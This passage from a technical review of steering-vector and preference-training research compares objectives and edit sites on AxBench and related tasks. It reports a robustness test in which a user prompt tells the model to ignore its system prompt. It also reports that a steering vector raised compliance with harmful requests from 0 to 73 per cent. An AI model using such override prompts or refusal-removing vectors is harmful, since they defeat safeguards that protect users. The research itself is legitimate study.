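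This may be why the two objectives find similar vectors. Wu and colleagues report high cosine similarity between the RePS and SFT vectors for the same concept, so they point in nearly the same direction. Their outputs can still differ at excessive strength. At a factor of 40, in an example about drying herbs, the RePS vector produced gushing but partly coherent phrases about joy, while the SFT vector produced mostly disconnected words. The judge's fluency scores fell in much the same way for both.

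### Scores for the three objectives

Each objective had the same number of training runs for tuning, 72 per method on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the Gemma-3 models. The table gives the overall scores, with layer numbers for the smaller models.

| Method | Objective | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
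| Vector | BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector | SFT | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector | RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | BiPO | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.188 | – | – |
| LoRA | SFT | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA | RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT | BiPO | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.084 | – | – |
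| LoReFT | SFT | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT | RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

Prompting beat the vectors, often by a wide margin, everywhere except at layer 10 of the smallest model, where the RePS vector beat prompting. Vectors trained with RePS beat those trained with SFT on all six sets, but the lead shrank to 0.011 on the 12B model and 0.041 on the 27B model. Wu and colleagues used a single random seed, and when they repeated two settings three times, the maximum scores differed by up to 0.05. RePS's lead on the larger models may therefore be noise.

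The last two columns don't isolate the effect of model size, because for the Gemma-3 models Wu and colleagues also used 100 concepts, improved the training data and raised the maximum answer length sixfold, to 768 tokens.

They also applied the vectors with negative factors to prompts that asked for the concept, and scored how well the model kept it out of its responses. SFT and RePS were about equal on the Gemma-2 models. On the 27B model, RePS scored 1.031 and SFT 0.940, while a system prompt that banned the concept scored 1.258. But system prompts were easier to override. In a separate test with 20 formatting and style rules, the user's prompt instructed the 27B model to ignore its system prompt. Prompting then scored at most 0.275, compared with 0.734 for the RePS vector and 0.700 for the SFT vector.

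*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a similar design for refusal, with DiffMean, SFT and one-directional RePS vectors at the same layer. It selects the trained vectors by validation loss, whereas Wu and colleagues selected theirs by the quality of the steered answers. Selecting by answer quality seems safer, because DPO's loss predicted the quality of summaries poorly.

### Training at several strengths

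Wu and colleagues varied the strength of their SFT and RePS vectors during training by drawing a steering factor at random for each step. The factors were 2, 4 and so on up to 20 for the Gemma-2 models, and ranged from 20 to 200 for the Gemma-3 models.

During training, the factor determines how fast the edit to the activation can grow. The usual optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients so that each number in the vector moves by roughly the learning rate per step, whatever the gradient's size. With a learning rate of 0.04, each number in the edit $\alpha\mathbf v$ changes by about 0.04 per step at a factor of 1 and by 0.4 at a factor of 10. Activations in these models are large. The learned vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30, and Wu and colleagues chose the factors so that the scaled vector would roughly match the typical length of an activation. Without sampled factors, steering scores varied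 much more across hyperparameter settings.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, agree that training at a fixed factor of 1 fails to produce effective vectors, but they learn the factor together with the direction. For activations of $n$ numbers, they start the factor in proportion to $\sqrt n$ and the vector's entries in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and scale the learning rates likewise. At $n=2{,}500$, the starting values are about 50 and 0.02, up to constants that they tune once per layer. Their product stays the same size in a wider model, and both contribute to the learning. Developers then don't have to search for the best factor after training, which in AxBench takes 70 generated answers per concept (five instructions at 14 factors).

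### Why BiPO might fall behind

Wu and colleagues think the reference model is the problem. In their view, BiPO keeps the steered model close to the original, which would almost never mention a concept such as casinos in an answer about finance. This remains a hypothesis, because they kept $\beta$ at 0.1 throughout and tuned only the layer, batch size, learning rate, number of epochs and dropout.

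The loss gives the hypothesis some support. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair's weight falls to 0.01 once the margin reaches 46. In the invented example, the concept answer starts 100 units of log-probability behind the ordinary one. At a margin of 46 it is still 54 behind, or about $10^{23}$ times less likely, but the pair now has little effect on BiPO's training. A smaller $\beta$ would let the margin grow larger before the weight fell this low, so training BiPO with several values of $\beta$ would test the hypothesis directly.

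BiPO may instead have done badly because it trained only at a factor of 1, rather than at sampled factors. Wu and colleagues say they chose BiPO's factors to suit it, and they tested it at factors up to 10. But SFT also did badly without sampling. The SFT vector in the first AxBench results trained at a factor of 1 and averaged 0.026, while SFT vectors trained with sampled factors averaged 0.650 on the same concepts. These two results come from different tuning searches, so sampling may not account for the whole difference. BiPO averaged 0.192, which is better than the only SFT vector trained without sampling.

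Training at a fixed factor of 1 could explain much of the vector's low score, but something else must have lowered the scores of the adapters, LoRA and LoReFT. LoRA's sampled factors ranged from 0.2 to 2 and averaged 1.1, so BiPO's fixed factor of 1 was hardly a disadvantage. LoRA trained with SFT also worked well without sampling, averaging 0.615 in the first AxBench results, compared with 0.640 with sampled factors. Yet LoRA trained with BiPO averaged only 0.176.

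Likelihood displacement is one possible explanation. BiPO rewards only the margin between the two answers, so the probability that the ordinary answer loses could go to text that resembles neither. The model would then score close to zero even though it had changed a lot. If concept scores are low, good fluency would suggest that the reference model is the cause, while poor fluency would suggest displacement.

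BiPO also assumes that a behaviour has an opposite. Subtracting a power-seeking vector should produce answers that decline power, but the opposite of mentioning casinos is an ordinary answer, which the model gives anyway. This can't be a full explanation either, because RePS also trained LoRA and LoReFT with negative factors, and both worked well on the smaller models. RePS used negative factors for these two because the edit that removes a direction applies only to vectors.

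Xu and colleagues tested a DPO-based method modelled on BiPO and reported results consistent with those of Wu and colleagues. That agreement makes a coding error less likely, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

*Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) describes a BiPO-like loss that produced too strong a steering vector. The loss summed log-probabilities over whole utterances, so longer utterances could contribute larger margins. RePS, unlike BiPO, divides by length. At full strength the vector made the model's replies too long, and it needed a separate scaling factor to reduce its effect. So including a reference model in the loss evidently does not guarantee a weak vector.

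### BiPO on the tasks it was built for

The original BiPO paper, *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, reports strong effects on two 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 rated Llama-2-7B-chat's answers for power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. A vector for complying with harmful requests raised the share of these requests that the model answered from 0 to 73 per cent, while two vectors computed from differences in activations left it at 0.

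The same paper found that steering had almost no effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy was 45.9 per cent without steering and between 45.4 and 46.0 per cent with the four persona vectors added or subtracted. With 1,710 questions, differences this small are well within sampling error. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test and a poor measure of fluency, and these runs used steering factors no larger than 1 in either direction.

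The change in behaviour levelled off as the number of epochs increased towards 20, and longer training did not reduce it. In the summarisation runs, quality often fell within a single epoch, but the two studies measured different things. The judge in the BiPO experiment rated only how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, so it could have missed a loss of quality.

The paper also compares BiPO with DPO on the power-seeking data, using rank-8 LoRA for DPO. The vector covered a wider range of behaviour, and rescaling or reversing the LoRA update did not give similar control. But the LoRA update was trained for 2 epochs and the vector for 20. BiPO also trains the vector to work in reverse, whereas nothing in DPO's loss does this for LoRA. Because the objective, the part of the model modified and the length of training all differed, the result cannot show that steering is better than adapting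 weights.

Wu and colleagues cite a report from Google DeepMind as evidence that BiPO works less well on production-sized models. The DeepMind team used BiPO to train vectors on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vector raised multiple-choice accuracy by 16 percentage points, compared with 17.8 for LoRA and 4 for putting the training questions in the prompt. On the second version of Gemini 1.5, BiPO still gained 17.6 points and reached 92.6 per cent, but prompting reached 95 per cent and LoRA at least as much. BiPO's gain on this test had not shrunk, but it no longer beat prompting because the new model learned far better from examples in its prompt.

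Vectors for the first version also lowered MMLU scores when the model reasoned step by step, and on the second version steering made free-form answers slightly worse. The team came to doubt TruthfulQA itself, since a vector might raise the score by learning simple patterns in the answer options. On the first version, a single update on one question had raised accuracy by more than 10 points, which looks more like a shortcut than a gain in factual accuracy. If so, even a single vector can overfit in this way. Vectors trained with ordinary DPO did about as well as those trained with BiPO, so training in both directions seems to have made little difference in this project.

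BiPO can work on large models. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) trained BiPO vectors for Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It tested checkpoints after 10, 15 and 20 epochs, and chose a 70B vector from epoch 10 because it combined coherent text with control over the behaviour.

The tasks may explain much of the contrast with AxBench. Two options in a multiple-choice question, or two short statements about wanting power, probably start much closer in log-probability than an ordinary answer and one full of casino terms. A margin of 46 is then enough to reverse the model's preference. The power-seeking vector was also trained on 642 pairs for about 3,200 updates. The AxBench vector for the smallest model was trained on 72 pairs for 72 updates, though at a learning rate 80 times as high.

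### Do fewer parameters limit overfitting?

On the larger models the vector beat both adapters, although it had the fewest adjustable values. Wu and colleagues used LoRA and LoReFT with rank 4 at four layers, which gives each about 32 times as many values as the vector, assuming LoRA adapts one square matrix per layer. With only 72 pairs per concept to train on, the adapters had more room to memorise the data, which may be why the vector did better.

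The smaller models don't fit this account. With RePS training at layer 20 of the 2B model, LoRA scored 0.793 and LoReFT 0.805, well above the vector's 0.606. On the 9B model, the vector scored higher than both at layer 20, but at layer 31 it was just below LoRA and well below LoReFT. Even full fine-tuning, which adjusts billions of values, scored 0.714 in the first AxBench results on concepts from layer 20 of the 2B model. The SFT vector later scored 0.568 on that set, though the fine-tuning score covers only 20 of its 500 concepts.

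The sites differed in location as well as size. The vector acted at one layer on every token, including those the model had just generated. LoRA and LoReFT each acted at four layers, but LoReFT acted only on the first five and last five tokens of the prompt. An edit confined to the prompt might lose its effect over a 768-token answer, though results from Bao and colleagues suggest this may be avoidable. Their jointly trained vectors did better on AxBench when added only to prompt tokens than when added throughout, and on a 32-billion-parameter model the prompt-only version could remain effective in contexts of about 1,000 tokens.

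Poor tuning is at least as plausible an explanation as overfitting. Wu and colleagues say that a more exhaustive hyperparameter search might improve the results for LoRA and LoReFT. They had to lower the learning rates for both to get good results on the Gemma-3 models. In their appendix, they say they left LoReFT out of the 27B benchmark because tuning it would have taken too many runs, although the main results include scores for it. A fall from 0.714 on the 12B model to 0.129 on the 27B model, both with SFT, looks more like failed training than memorisation.

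The search may also have favoured the vector. It used only three concepts, which Wu and colleagues chose from ten by training RePS vectors and keeping the concepts whose scores best followed the average. These concepts were representative for RePS vectors, but not necessarily for LoRA or LoReFT.

The evidence is clearer that trained methods can struggle with new kinds of prompts. In the original AxBench data, the training instructions for mathematical concepts came from mathematics datasets, while the test instructions were general requests. Scores differed considerably between text, code and mathematics, and Wu and colleagues suspected this mismatch was the cause. For the Gemma-3 models, they drew all training instructions from the general text pool. The parameter-count explanation predicts that the mismatch would hurt the adapters more than the vector, but they did not report whether it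 did.

A proper test of that explanation would vary the rank of one kind of edit while keeping its layer, tokens and sampled factors the same, then compare scores on training and test instructions. If extra parameters cause overfitting, the gap between the two scores should widen as the rank increases. The AxBench scores come only from test instructions, so they cannot show such a gap.

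## The same objectives applied to weights, adapters and activations

In the AxBench comparison, the steering vector acted at one layer while LoRA and LoReFT each acted at four, so differences between them could come from the kind of edit or from the number of layers edited. Xu and colleagues always edited a single layer. They trained one weight matrix, a LoRA update to that matrix, and a steering vector, each with both SFT and RePS. In an appendix, they trained all three with a DPO-based loss modelled on BiPO, which did badly on AxBench for every kind of edit. The choice between SFT and RePS mattered slightly more than the kind of edit on one model, and less on the other.

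Xu and colleagues worked with two chat models, editing layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They used three tasks. Psychopathy is a classification task about personality, on which both models scored 50 per cent before any edit. PowerSeeking requires free-form answers, which GPT-4.1 mini rated from 0 to 4. The third task used ten AxBench concepts. AxBench's own test instructions have no matched pairs of answers, so they split the 72 training pairs for each concept into 64 for training and 8 for testing.

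### Three edits as one added term

Xu and colleagues describe all three edits as adding $\alpha(\Delta\mathbf W\,\mathbf h_i+\Delta\mathbf b)$ to the activation. Fine-tuning a matrix and its bias uses both terms, LoRA uses only the first, and a steering vector uses only the second.

LoRA is most like a steering vector at rank 1, where $\mathbf A\mathbf h_i$ is a single number. The update then adds a multiple of the same direction $\mathbf B$ to every activation, but the multiple depends on the input. With $\mathbf B=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf A=(0.5,0)$, the update adds $(1,0)$ to an activation of $(2,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ to an activation of $(-2,1)$. A steering vector of $(1,0)$ would add $(1,0)$ to both.

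The shared formula describes only one linear step, so it does not show that the three edits can produce the same behaviour. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with steering in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. For small edits, changing the activation that enters the MLP has nearly the same effect as changing the MLP's weights, except for changes to the MLP's output matrix. Reproducing those changes is possible with an edit after the MLP. Xu and colleagues trained this output matrix in their weight and LoRA runs, and added their vectors to the residual stream.

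Weight edits and activation edits have different limits. In a simplified layer that computes $x+\mathbf W F(x)$, changing $\mathbf W$ affects only the second term, whereas a linear edit to the sum changes both terms together. Adila and colleagues came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy by editing after the sum, while training only 0.04 per cent of the parameters. But their edits depended on the activation being changed, so the result is little evidence of how well a vector that is the same for every input would work.

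### Preference and utility log-odds

A steered model can fail by ignoring the concept or by writing bad text. Xu and colleagues measure these separately, using two answers to the same prompt: $A_p$, which shows the concept, and $A_n$, which does not. Let $\mathcal L_p$ and $\mathcal L_n$ be the losses on the two answers, meaning their negative log-probabilities. The preference log-odds are

$$\log\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)}=\mathcal L_n-\mathcal L_p,$$

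and the utility log-odds are

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s},\qquad s=P(A_p)+P(A_n).$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the model gives either of the two answers, and $1-s$ is the probability that it writes anything else.

Suppose the losses are 2 for the concept answer and 4 for the other answer. The probabilities are then 0.135 and 0.018, so the preference log-odds are 2.0 and the utility log-odds are about −1.7. If stronger steering raises the losses to 5 and 12, the preference log-odds rise to 7.0 and the utility log-odds fall to about −5.0. The concept answer is now far more likely relative to the other answer, but the model is 20 times less likely to write it than before.

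This is likelihood displacement again. The margin in the DPO loss is the change in preference log-odds from the reference model to the trained one, so here it has grown by 5. The loss decreases as the margin grows, and it has no term that penalises the fall in utility.

Xu and colleagues define utility in words as the ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer, with or without the concept, but the formula measures something narrower. If a prompt asks for a restaurant review, any readable review should count under their definition. The formula counts only two exact texts, so moving probability to a differently worded good review lowers the score as much as moving it to nonsense. Long answers also score very low, even on a model that writes well. If the likelier of two 100-token answers has a loss of 50 and the other has a much higher loss, the utility log-odds are about −50.

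Xu and colleagues derive both measures by assuming that preference and utility are independent, so that each answer's probability is a shared utility multiplied by a preference. No measurement of the two answers could contradict this assumption, because any two probabilities can be written as their total multiplied by each answer's share of it.

For answers of different lengths, they allow the average loss per token in place of the total. This can leave the utility log-odds undefined, because the resulting "probabilities" can add up to more than 1. For example, average losses of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.61 and 0.55.

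### What happens as the edit gets stronger

Xu and colleagues varied the steering factor for each trained edit, including the weight and LoRA updates. The preference log-odds rose roughly linearly at small factors, then flattened. The utility log-odds were highest near a factor of zero, fell on both sides and eventually levelled off. In some runs, a small edit in one direction or the other raised utility slightly. The curves had similar shapes for weights, LoRA and vectors, and for SFT and RePS.

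The curves have similar shapes, but they cannot show which site loses less utility for the same gain in preference, because a steering factor of 2 can be a large change for a weight update and a small one for a vector. The paper plots utility and preference separately against the steering factor. Plotting them against each other would allow that comparison.

### Leaving the region that later layers can read

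Their explanation assumes that a model's activations normally occupy a manifold, a small part of the available space. Later layers have learned to process activations from this region. A small edit stays close to it and mainly changes how strongly the concept appears. A large edit can leave the region, and the later layers then produce unreliable text.

To turn this into a curve, Xu and colleagues assume that the ability of later layers to read an activation decays with strength as

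$$D(\alpha)=\Big(1+\frac{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2}{L}\Big)^{-p}.$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the strength at which the edited activation meets the manifold, $L$ sets how far it can move before decay becomes serious, and $p$ sets how fast the decay then proceeds. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three. The two log-odds follow

$$\text{preference}=(k\alpha+c)\,D(\alpha)+b,\qquad \text{utility}=c'D(\alpha)+b'.$$

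The term $k\alpha$ is the direct push towards the concept. Utility has no such term because Xu and colleagues assume that the concept direction is perpendicular to the direction that governs utility.

The table works this out for $L=100$, $\alpha_0=0$ and $k=1$, with $c$ and $b$ at zero.

| Strength | Decay, $p=\tfrac12$ | Preference, $p=\tfrac12$ | Decay, $p=1$ | Preference, $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
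| 2 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 4.47 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 7.07 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 8.94 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 9.81 | 0.04 | 1.92 |

The same formula can give curves of different shapes, depending on $p$. At $p=\tfrac12$, preference flattens towards 10, much like the measured curves. At $p=1$ it peaks and then falls, and with $p$ below one half it would keep rising.

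### How much the fitted curves prove

Xu and colleagues measure the curves' fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. A perfect fit scores 1, a flat line at the average scores 0, and a curve that fits worse than that line scores below 0. On the training pairs, $R^2$ ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, with most values above 0.95.

These are good fits, but the preference curve has nine adjustable constants and the utility curve has eight. Formulas with that many constants can fit almost any smooth curve that rises and bends, or peaks and declines. The constants are also hard to interpret because, when $\alpha$ is close to $\alpha_0$, the curve depends almost entirely on the ratio $p/L$, so very different values of $p$ and $L$ can give nearly the same curve. The fit also does not measure how far an activation is from a manifold.

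In a harder test, Xu and colleagues fitted curves on training pairs and used them to predict the results on test pairs. The table shows $R^2$ for the preference curves on AxBench.

| Site | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, RePS | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | −4.25 | −1.16 | −12.03 | −3.82 |
| LoRA | −0.56 | 0.74 | −0.40 | −0.13 |
| Vector | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The paper concludes that the curves generalise well overall, with occasional failures for LoRA and weights. On AxBench, however, the curves usually failed for those two sites. The utility curves transferred better, with $R^2$ of at least 0.95 for LoRA and the trained vectors, but they also failed for weights on Qwen.

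Training affected the pairs it used differently from new pairs for the same concept, and the difference was largest at the site with the most adjustable values. This is some evidence about overfitting in the textbook sense, which scores on test instructions alone could not provide. The preference curves for weights and LoRA mostly transferred well on Psychopathy and PowerSeeking, which had 500 training examples each. One would expect this if the larger edits had partly memorised the 64 AxBench pairs.

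The test sample was also small, with only eight pairs per concept. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, since the vector curves transferred on the same pairs. But $R^2$ exaggerates some failures, because even a small error gives a large negative value if preference hardly varied with strength on the test pairs. $R^2$ also doesn't show whether the training curve predicted too much preference or too little, and memorisation would make it predict too much.

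*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which Xu and colleagues followed in choosing layers, tested its own curves differently, by leaving out some steering strengths, fitting the curves to the rest and predicting the missing values, ten times over. This guards against a formula that fits only because it is flexible enough to match any set of points, though a successful prediction would not show why the curve has its shape.

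### A rival explanation and more direct tests

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, obtained similar curves without assuming a manifold. They analysed a simplified language model that has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly, and steered it with a difference-of-means vector. The probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases. Steering can only raise the model's average loss on ordinary text, because the unsteered model already predicts its training data as well as possible. Near zero, this loss rises with the square of the strength.

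Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the plateau at high steering strength in a real transformer to normalisation. The model rescales the final activation before it computes token probabilities, so only the activation's direction affects them. Suppose the original activation has length 100, the steering vector has length 1 and the two are perpendicular. Leaving aside what later layers add, both contribute equally at a strength of 100. At 1,000, the sum points almost exactly along the steering vector, and the prompt has little influence on the next token. Experiments on eleven language models showed the predicted patterns, though in some cases punctuation replaced words related to the concept.

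The two explanations are compatible, since an activation dominated by a steering vector is probably also unlike those the later layers usually receive. But Xu and colleagues' curves are not enough to distinguish between the two.

For that, researchers need to move an activation back towards the normal region and see whether the text improves. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic examples, on a billion activations from a Llama model. After steering an activation, they mixed it half and half with random noise and used the diffusion model to remove the noise. This moves the activation towards naturally occurring ones while keeping some of its meaning.

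When the concept was expressed equally strongly, the corrected activations gave more fluent text. This held for 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into separate features) and for vectors that produce three personality traits. In one example with an "evil" persona, corrected steering at strength 3 had the same fluency score as uncorrected steering at strength 2. This is much better evidence for the off-manifold account than a close fit, but it is incomplete. Strong steering still reduced fluency after the correction, and Luo and colleagues corrected only steered activations, not those changed by weight or LoRA updates.

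*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests another consequence of the account. If the region is curved, a straight edit can leave it even when both ends of the path lie inside. For example, if the activations for the seven days of the week lay on a ring, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would cut across the empty middle. The paper fitted a curved surface to the model's activations on questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. Edits along this surface moved the answers smoothly from one day to the next, but straight edits produced outputs far from the model's usual ones. These tasks have an unusually orderly structure, and a concept such as "online gambling" may have no comparable curve.

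### SPLIT, a loss for both measures

Xu and colleagues used their two measures to design a new training objective, SPLIT:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SPLIT}}=\lambda_p\mathcal L_p+\lambda_n\mathcal L_n+\gamma\max\big(0,\ \theta-(\mathcal L_n-\mathcal L_p)\big).$$

The first two terms apply SFT to both answers, which keeps their combined probability high. The third raises the preference log-odds only until they reach a target $\theta$. This term resembles the hinge loss in SLiC but has no reference model.

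Below the target, the total weight on $\mathcal L_p$ is $\lambda_p+\gamma$ and the weight on $\mathcal L_n$ is $\lambda_n-\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is larger than $\lambda_n$, training pushes the ordinary answer down until the gap reaches $\theta$, then pushes both answers up. If $\gamma$ is smaller, training never pushes the ordinary answer down, but raises the concept answer faster.

SPLIT can therefore reject a change that DPO would reward. With both $\lambda$s at 1, $\theta$ at 5 and $\gamma$ at 2, losses of 2 and 4 give a total of 12, while losses of 5 and 12 give 17. SPLIT therefore favours the first state, even though preference is higher in the second. This protection depends on the settings, because with $\gamma$ above about 3.7, SPLIT also ranks the second state as better.

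The SFT terms work like the likelihood term that stopped refusals from falling in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, except that SPLIT also keeps the answer without the concept likely, even though the steered model isn't supposed to give it. It does this because both answers are coherent replies to the prompt, and keeping both likely should discourage edits that damage the text in general.

### The AxBench scores by objective and site

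GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers for concept, relevance and fluency, and the table gives the harmonic mean of the three scores, which ranges from 0 to 2. Without any edit, Gemma scored 0.495 and Qwen 0.471.

| Objective | Gemma, weights | Gemma, LoRA | Gemma, vector | Qwen, weights | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DiffMean) | – | – | 1.055 | – | – | 0.995 |
| DPO-based | 0.566 | 0.564 | 0.631 | – | – | – |
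| SFT | 1.454 | 1.519 | 1.449 | 1.129 | 1.318 | 1.580 |
| RePS | 1.636 | 1.653 | 1.555 | 1.416 | 1.401 | 1.641 |
| SPLIT | 1.623 | 1.641 | 1.648 | 1.433 | 1.636 | 1.650 |

The clearest result is that the DPO-based loss performed poorly whether it was used to train weights, LoRA adapters or steering vectors. Replacing it with SFT raised Gemma's score by 0.82 to 0.95, while scores under the DPO-based loss differed by less than 0.07 across the three sites.

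The other scores suggest that the DPO-based edits did poorly because they were too weak, as Wu and colleagues suspected of BiPO, rather than because they damaged the text. The edits reached 91 to 99 per cent accuracy on Psychopathy, but on PowerSeeking they scored between 1.87 and 1.93, against 1.87 for the unedited model. They changed which answer the model picked in a classification task but hardly affected what it wrote. On AxBench, their harmonic scores were slightly higher than their concept scores, which were between 0.53 and 0.58, so answers that did include the concept must have been mostly fluent and relevant. However, at least 34 of the 80 AxBench answers at each site scored zero for the concept, and the averages do not show how fluent those answers were. Xu and colleagues also do not report the $\beta$ or the steering strength they used with this loss.

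The differences between SFT and RePS are smaller. On Gemma, RePS scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher than SFT, depending on the site, while sites differed by at most 0.10 under either objective, so the objective appears to have mattered more than the site. But each score averages only 80 answers, and the paper gives no error bars. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6, which is only a guess, the standard error of a difference between two independent averages is about 0.09. RePS scored higher at all three sites, which is more convincing than any single gain, though the three runs shared the same test prompts.

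On Qwen, the site mattered more. Scores differed between sites by 0.45 under SFT and by 0.24 under RePS, and the vector scored highest both times. RePS raised the score for weights by 0.29, but raised the scores for LoRA and the vector by less than 0.09 each.

On Qwen, the vector's advantage over weights came mostly from relevance and fluency. Under SFT, the concept scores were 1.54 for weights and 1.58 for the vector, so they accounted for little of the difference in the harmonic mean. Training a whole matrix on 64 pairs may have damaged the model more generally, which would fit the poor transfer of the preference curves. Too high a steering factor would produce the same pattern. Xu and colleagues evaluated the edits at strengths fixed in advance, so a lower factor might have restored much of the lost quality.

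Comparing DiffMean with the trained vectors isolates the effect of training, because both edit the same layer in the same way. DiffMean has no preference loss to overfit, yet it scored 0.39 to 0.50 below the vectors trained with SFT and RePS on Gemma, and 0.59 to 0.65 below them on Qwen. On each model, the smallest of these gaps exceeds the largest difference between sites under any one objective.

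SPLIT had the highest concept score at every site on both models but not always the highest harmonic mean, although the paper says that it consistently outscored the baselines. On Gemma, RePS had a higher harmonic mean than SPLIT with weights, by 1.636 to 1.623, and with LoRA, by 1.653 to 1.641. Those leads are far too small to matter in a sample of 80, as is SPLIT's lead of 0.009 over RePS for the vector on Qwen. SPLIT's only large gain over RePS was 0.23, for LoRA on Qwen. With SPLIT, the sites on Gemma were within 0.03 of one another, and on Qwen LoRA nearly caught up with the vector while weights stayed about 0.2 behind.

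Which objective does better also depends on the task. On PowerSeeking, RePS did better than SFT on both models when used to train LoRA or vectors, but worse when used to train weights. On Psychopathy, the vector trained with RePS reached 88 per cent on Qwen, compared with 97 per cent for SFT.

Results from one layer per model are limited evidence for ranking sites. Wu and colleagues had also used RePS on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, where the vector scored 0.26 higher than LoRA at layer 20 but 0.01 lower at layer 31. Xu and colleagues found LoRA ahead by 0.10 at layer 20. Their LoRA edited one layer instead of four, and their test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts. Either difference could have reversed the order.

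## What preference training changes inside the model

Xu and colleagues showed that a weight update is equivalent to adding a vector to an activation, though the vector can differ between prompts. If DPO in practice adds nearly the same vector for every prompt, it is a compute-intensive way to find a steering vector, and DPO and activation steering should fail in similar ways.

### One training step as a small steering step

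Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, prove that one step of gradient descent on a preference loss is equivalent to steering with a factor equal to the learning rate. Their loss is the average of $-\log\frac{P(y_w\mid x)}{P(y_l\mid x)}$. If each response is a single token, the softmax denominators cancel and the loss becomes

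$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\big[\langle\mathbf h_x,\ \mathbf u_w-\mathbf u_l\rangle\big],$$

where $\mathbf h_x$ is the last-layer activation and $\mathbf u_w$ and $\mathbf u_l$ are the unembeddings of the two tokens. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the activation adds $\eta$ times the average of $\mathbf u_w-\mathbf u_l$, just as a steering vector would. At earlier layers the vector is different, but the argument is the same.

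This loss omits DPO's $\sigma$, $\beta$ and reference model, but the DPO gradient initially weights every pair by one half, so DPO's first step points in the same direction and is $\beta/2$ times as long.

A bigger gap is that the proof moves activations, whereas preference training normally moves weights. Suppose a layer computes $\mathbf W\mathbf h$, and let $\mathbf g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on training example $i$, where the input is $\mathbf h_i$. One step on $\mathbf W$ changes the output for a new input $\mathbf h$ by

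$$-\eta\,\mathbb E_i\big[(\mathbf h_i\cdot\mathbf h)\,\mathbf g_i\big].$$

A steering vector would add $-\eta\,\mathbb E_i[\mathbf g_i]$ for every input. The weight update does the same, up to scale, only if the input $\mathbf h$ has the same inner product with every training input. If $\mathbf h$ is perpendicular to all of them, the output for $\mathbf h$ does not change. Activations tend to have positive inner products with one another, so most prompts will share part of the shift, but the rest of the shift depends on the prompt.

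The equivalence weakens further over many steps. Each step computes its gradient from the model as updated by the previous step, and DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Wolf and colleagues describe fine-tuning as many small changes on several behaviours that add up to a large one, and steering as a single large step in one direction. They therefore expect fine-tuning to preserve other abilities better. Steering has the advantage that its strength can be changed while the model is in use.

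### How benefit and damage grow with strength

Wolf and colleagues also work out what happens as the steering step gets larger. Let $B$ be the probability of a desired answer minus the probability of an undesired one, and $B_0$ its value without steering. They assume that steering moves the last-layer activation by a distance proportional to the factor $\alpha$, and that this movement favours every desired answer over every undesired one by at least some minimum amount. Then

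$$B(\alpha)\ \ge\ \tanh\big(\kappa\alpha+\operatorname{artanh}B_0\big),$$

where the constant $\kappa$ combines the two assumptions. The bound rises roughly in proportion to $\alpha$ at first, unless $B_0$ is close to $-1$, and then levels off towards 1.

For questions unrelated to the behaviour, they assume that steering adds random noise to the logits of the likely answers. Suppose it raises the logit of one wrong answer by $s$ and lowers the logit of an equally likely wrong answer by $s$. The combined weight of the two wrong answers relative to the correct one grows by a factor of $(e^s+e^{-s})/2$, or about $1+s^2/2$ for small $s$. The terms proportional to $s$ cancel, so the damage grows with the square of the steering strength.

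The table shows an invented case with $B_0=-0.5$, $\kappa=1$ and $s=\alpha$. The correct answer to an unrelated question starts at 0.8, and two wrong answers start at 0.1 each.

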